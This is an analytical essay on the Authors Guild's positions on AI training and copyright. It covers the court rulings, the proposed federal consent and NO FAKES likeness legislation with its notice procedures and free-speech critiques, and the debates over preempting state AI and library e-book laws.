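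Judge Vince Chhabria took dilution much more seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later. The Guild quotes his warning that training on copyrighted works "often will dramatically undermine the market for those works". Meta still won, because the authors who sued had not produced meaningful evidence that its model was diluting the market for their books. The Guild's filing mentions that outcome only in the title of a court order in a footnote. Chhabria thought that other authors with better evidence might often win, so his opinion is useful to the Guild as a guide for future plaintiffs, although neither his opinion nor Alsup's binds other judges.

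ROSS Intelligence, an AI developer, used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing search tool. In September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled that this was not fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (*The Rio Times*, November 2026) reported that the judges distinguished the tool from generative AI. The decision helps an author whose work a developer has used to build a direct competitor, but it leaves open whether a chatbot that can write novels, among thousands of other things, counts as one.

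The Guild's own class action against OpenAI and Microsoft could come closer to an answer, since it gives the Guild a chance to offer the evidence of lost sales that Chhabria found missing. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026) reported that the case was still pending, alongside suits by news publishers. The judge had yet to rule on summary judgment, which would decide some or all of the case without a trial. The losing side will almost certainly appeal.

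### A right to sue over consent

Congress could give authors a right of consent without waiting for the courts. On July 16, 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the use of "copyrighted works for AI training" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Senate Hearing 119-202*, 2025). The thriller writer David Baldacci, a plaintiff in the Guild's case against OpenAI, told the senators that AI companies could have used dictionaries if they had needed only words, but that they had wanted complete stories with believable characters and dialogue.

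In written answers to senators after the hearing, Baldacci (2025) called unlicensed training "an existential threat" to the writing profession. He argued that it lets users produce copycat books, fills the market with cheap ones, deprives authors of licensing income and encourages piracy. He also gave $20,000 as authors' mean writing income in 2022, whereas the Guild reports a median for full-time authors. The difference matters because a few authors, Baldacci among them, sell enormous numbers of books, and their earnings pull the mean well above what a typical writer makes.

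The following Monday, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. The bill would create a new federal tort, or civil wrong, allowing people to sue AI companies in federal court for using their copyrighted works or personal data without consent (Currier, 2025, *Trump's Comments Undermine AI Action Plan, Threaten Copyright*).

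A novelist who found her book in a training set would therefore have a claim unless the developer had obtained what the Authors Guild calls "clear, affirmative consent". She might win even if training is fair use, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement and her claim would be separate. Senator Blackburn's draft would reach a similar result by narrowing fair use.

The Guild welcomed the bill and urged Congress to pass it quickly. The bill would establish the consent rule the Guild has wanted since 2023, but it would also apply well beyond professional writing. Developers would need permission from bloggers, people who post reviews and anyone whose personal data they used, so Sag's objection about scale would apply in full. Three months after welcoming the bill, the Guild told the White House that AI companies do not need to license everything on the open internet. The two positions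 would be easier to reconcile if the bill covered only commercially published work, or if the Guild explained how developers could obtain consent from everyone else.

Small developers would probably struggle most because they have less money for permissions or lawsuits. Authors Alliance had already warned in March that litigation was discouraging start-ups and researchers, and a new ground for suing would add to their legal risk. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

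## Likeness protection and the preemption of state AI laws

A right of consent over AI training would let a novelist keep her books out of a model, but it would not stop someone from cloning her voice. Anyone with a recording of one public reading can now use software to narrate a whole audiobook in her voice. Her remedies depend mostly on which state's law applies. Congress is considering a national likeness right and must also decide how much state law to preempt in return.

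### The NO FAKES Act

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, before the U.S. Senate, would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" imitation that people can readily identify as a particular person. Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn introduced this version on May 20, 2026, and a committee rewrote it into its current form in June.

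The novelist could not sell the right outright during her lifetime, but she could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed agreement describing the intended uses. A replica made under a licence could stay in use on the same terms after the licence ended, which weakens the ten-year limit. For example, an audiobook in her cloned voice might remain on sale long after she had stopped licensing new ones.

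Her heirs would hold the right for ten years after her death. They could renew it five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they could show that her voice or image was still in authorised public use. Under the June text, an old recording of her still on sale would be enough.

The bill would make people liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, or for distributing a product or service mainly designed or marketed for making unauthorised replicas of specific people. Cloning someone's voice in private would not make a person liable, and a company that sold a general-purpose voice tool would not be liable for what its customers did with it. Liability would also require knowing that the replica was unauthorised, or deliberately avoiding finding out.

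An individual who knowingly published the fake audiobook would owe her at least $5,000, and a company would owe at least $25,000. If her losses plus the profits from the fake exceeded that minimum, she could claim those instead. Labelling the voice as AI-generated would not be a defence.

#### Notice and counter-notice

Suppose the audiobook appears on a video-sharing site. The novelist would send the site a signed notice identifying the recording and stating her good-faith belief that it was unauthorised and that no exclusion applied. The site would have to take it down as soon as feasible and remove any later uploads that matched its digital fingerprint. If she did not know who had posted it, a court clerk could issue a subpoena for the person's identity.

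The uploader could send a counter-notice, under penalty of perjury, explaining why the recording was lawful. The site could restore it after at least 14 days, unless the novelist sued. Anyone who knowingly made a false statement in a notice or counter-notice, or who failed to consider the issues in good faith, would owe at least $25,000.

A site that ignored valid notices could owe far more than the uploader, up to $750,000 per work if it made no good-faith effort to follow the rules. Sites could not rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects them from most lawsuits over what users post, because the bill classifies the new right as intellectual property, which Section 230 doesn't cover.

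#### Exclusions

The bill excludes replicas in genuine news and sports coverage, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as uses too brief to matter. It also excludes documentaries and historical or biographical works, even partly fictionalised ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas. The bill exempts non-profit libraries and archives that meet certain conditions, and accredited non-profit colleges and schools acting without a commercial purpose.

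Some of the exclusions would help writers. For example, a biographer adapting her book for television could recreate her subject's voice if the programme made clear that the recording was not real. A novel about a living person would not need an exclusion, because prose is not a digital replica.

The June text adds protection from liability for accidental resemblance. If an audiobook's synthetic narrator happened to sound like an Ohio schoolteacher unknown to the public, the publisher would not owe her anything.

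### What writers would gain

The Authors Guild advised on the NO FAKES Act and endorsed it when the senators introduced an earlier version in July 2024. It said the law would give authors a remedy against cloned narration, deepfake videos of them speaking, and realistic AI images of them in marketing. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, includes Rasenberger's endorsement of the 2026 version, which repeats her 2024 statement almost word for word.

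The NO FAKES Act would benefit most writers only modestly. Professional narrators read most audiobooks, so if someone cloned the voice on a novelist's audiobook, the claim would usually belong to the narrator. The act would not apply to a pirated audiobook that used a generic synthetic voice, although copying the novel's text without a license would already infringe the novelist's copyright.

In 2024 the Guild pointed out a bigger gap in the NO FAKES Act, which "does not protect against text-based, AI-generated imitations" or the appropriation of authors' names and styles. Someone could still prompt a chatbot by name for a thriller in the novelist's style and sell the result. If the seller put her name on the cover, she might have a claim under trademark law or her state's right of publicity, but the bill would give her no further protection. The broader federal right of publicity that the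 Guild has sought since 2023 would cover both her name and her style.

Voices are easier for lawmakers to protect than writing styles. A jury can listen to two recordings and decide whether they sound like the same person, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a spare, gloomy detective novel was too similar to another writer's novels in that style.

OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok, which oppose authors on other issues, also endorsed the 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act. The bill would burden OpenAI relatively little because it doesn't restrict AI training and it protects general-purpose tools. Its progress is therefore a poor guide to whether a consent rule would pass, since that rule would burden OpenAI heavily.

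The Guild may regard the bill as secondary. Its delegation was on Capitol Hill the day the senators introduced the bill and met both Coons and Blackburn, but the Guild left the bill off its published list of those the delegation supported.

### The free-speech objections

Opponents object that the bill requires permission by default and treats free speech as an exception. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act* argues that speakers would have to guess whether their reporting was "bona fide", or whether their historical film contained more than "some degree of fictionalization". The complaint is reasonable because those phrases will stay vague until courts interpret them, and a small film-maker may drop a scene rather than pay for the lawsuit that settles what they mean.

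The letter also argues that Congress has no power to create the right, because the Constitution lets it grant intellectual property only to authors and inventors for their writings and discoveries. This argument is less persuasive. The bill covers only conduct that affects interstate or foreign commerce, and Congress already relies on its power over commerce for trademark law, which protects things that are neither writings nor discoveries.

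Writers are on both sides of this argument. In July 2025, Authors Alliance said in *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) that the version then before Congress did not meaningfully address the concerns critics had raised since 2024. The Guild is mainly concerned about authors being imitated, while Authors Alliance is concerned about authors who want to depict other people.

The sponsors' main changes for the 2026 version were to add the exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions and the counter-notice. The law firm Manatt explains in *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* that earlier drafts gave people who posted a replica no formal way to contest its removal, and that the new procedure follows the one in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law on online copyright infringement.

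The new procedure would be much harder on the person who posted the material than on the person complaining. A notice would need only an electronic signature, but a counter-notice would need a physical one, witnessed in person by a notary, which the 1998 law does not require. The uploader would also have to provide an address and telephone number, which the site would pass on to the complainant, so an anonymous satirist would have to give up anonymity to try to get a video back. Even then, the site would not have to restore it.

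Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has asked whether the bill could apply to satire like that published by *The Onion*. The bill's satire exclusion would probably protect such work in court, but it might not keep it online. A site that received a notice about an obvious parody could avoid liability by taking it down. Leaving it up would risk at least $25,000 if a judge decided it wasn't satire. The bill reduces damages for a site that reasonably believed the material was not a replica, but not for one that reasonably believed it was satire. A two-week removal could easily outlast the news story the parody was about.

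The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). CyberScoop reported a voice vote and broad support, but also that members of both parties wanted further changes. Coons answered that the bill already protected free speech.

On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The Senate had not passed it by early December. BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action on the House version since its referral to the House Judiciary Committee on May 20.

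### State laws and the ten-year moratorium

The NO FAKES Act would preempt some state law, but less than its sponsors' summary suggests. Blackburn's office says it would preempt "future state laws regulating digital replicas". The bill would block state claims over replicas in expressive works, such as films, songs and audiobooks, except claims under state laws that existed on January 2, 2025. It would also preserve state laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas, regardless of when they were passed.

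Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 would therefore survive preemption. It added voice to the state's existing protection for names, photographs and likenesses, and the Nashville Songwriters Association International describes the NO FAKES Act as an attempt to offer the same tools nationwide. California's laws on replicas of performers took effect on January 1, 2025, which probably explains the bill's cut-off date. A novelist in either state could use the state or federal law, whichever served her better. But a state law passed in 2027 to give authors stronger protection against cloned narration would be preempted.

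In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. For writers, the clearest loss would have been California's law on disclosing training data, which the Guild had sponsored and which had not yet taken effect. The effect on the ELVIS Act was less certain because the bill made exceptions for laws that treated AI like other technology.

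Opposition came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, who warned that the moratorium would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that made some allowance for likeness laws, then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

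Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in a letter that a broad moratorium would favour "a few, deep-pocketed companies". A letter from Representative Matsui's office (2025) opposed both the defence-bill plan and any attempt to make federal money depend on states giving up their AI laws. Congressional leaders left preemption out of the defence bill in early December.

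On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous. The order did not repeal any state law, so California could keep enforcing its disclosure rules unless a court blocked them or Congress passed a statute overriding them.

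### The Guild's record on preemption

The Guild had an obvious reason to oppose the moratorium, but there is little public record of what it said in 2025. It did not sign the May 23 or November 19 coalition letters against preemption. *Letters and Briefs*, an archive of the Guild's advocacy, lists no letter on the subject that year. The archive is incomplete, since it omits the comments the Guild sent to the White House in March 2025, so the Guild may have written a letter or raised the matter privately. Its October filing to the White House was mainly about copyright.

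Other creative organisations did take a public position. In June 2025 the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA (2025) wrote to senators against the moratorium, and in November the Directors Guild of America opposed the second attempt (*DGA Statement on Proposed Federal Moratorium of State-Level AI Regulations*, 2025). Their statements are not evidence of the Authors Guild's views.

The evidence from 2026 is better, though it concerns a bill that also covers many other issues. In March, Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would displace state AI laws, declare that unauthorised AI training is not fair use, and set federal rules on children's safety and AI developers' liability for harm.

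*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), which Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published in April, quotes the Guild praising the draft for offering "clarity and legal certainty" and urging Congress to advance it. Blackburn's office cut the statement in several places, and the published part doesn't mention state law. When the Guild lobbied for the draft in May, it gave the fair use provision as its reason. The Guild was evidently willing to support a bill that would displace state laws, but that doesn't mean it wanted them displaced.

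### The White House framework and later drafts

Blackburn wrote her draft partly to carry out the White House's plans. In its March 2026 framework, the White House had asked Congress for one national set of AI rules and listed protecting creators among its objectives. The framework supported a federal right against unauthorised replicas, which the Recording Industry Association of America cited as recommending the NO FAKES Act. But it did not include a right for authors to refuse the use of their work in AI training.

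The framework asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. This request threatens California's disclosure law more than Tennessee's ELVIS Act, because the California law regulates developers, while the ELVIS Act mostly concerns what people do with a voice or an image. Congress could therefore protect writers' voices and, in the same bill, take away one of their few ways to find out whether a company had used their books.

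By June 2026, Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine the NO FAKES Act, children's safety rules, and preemption of state laws on some subjects, according to a spokesperson quoted by ArcaMax. The negotiations ran into trouble that summer, when Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their own draft bill, which would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft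 that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December, and Blackburn's act was still a discussion draft.

### Library e-books and the question of principle

The Guild has argued for federal preemption of state legislation on library e-books. Several states have considered bills to limit the terms on which publishers license e-books to libraries, which often pay more than ordinary readers for copies that expire. The Guild testified that the federal Copyright Act already preempted one of these bills, Rhode Island's S2525. It argued that only Congress can legislate on copyright and that the bill would interfere with the right of authors and publishers to decide whom to license and on what terms. A federal court had accepted a similar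 argument in 2022, when it struck down a Maryland law on library e-books.

These positions might be consistent if the Guild accepts federal law displacing state law only where federal protection replaces it. The NO FAKES Act fits this principle well because authors everywhere would gain a right in exchange for a limit on future state laws. Blackburn's draft fits less well because, although it would give authors a strong rule on training, it would also displace state laws on matters unrelated to writing, and people who relied on those laws might get nothing comparable.

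The e-book bills don't fit this pattern, because they would help libraries in a way that federal copyright law does not. The Guild's position is easier to explain by its members' interests, because it supports whichever government gives authors more control over their work. Those interests also explain why it sponsored California's disclosure law. The position is legally consistent, since the Copyright Act already makes the rights it grants exclusively a matter of federal law, while states have had more freedom to legislate on voices and disclosure.

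A compromise like the White House framework would be a harder test of the Guild's replacement principle. Authors would gain a federal right over their voices and permission to bargain collectively, but could lose California's disclosure law without gaining a right to refuse AI training on their work. If the Guild holds to the principle, it should oppose such a deal unless Congress adds a federal disclosure rule at least as strong as California's.
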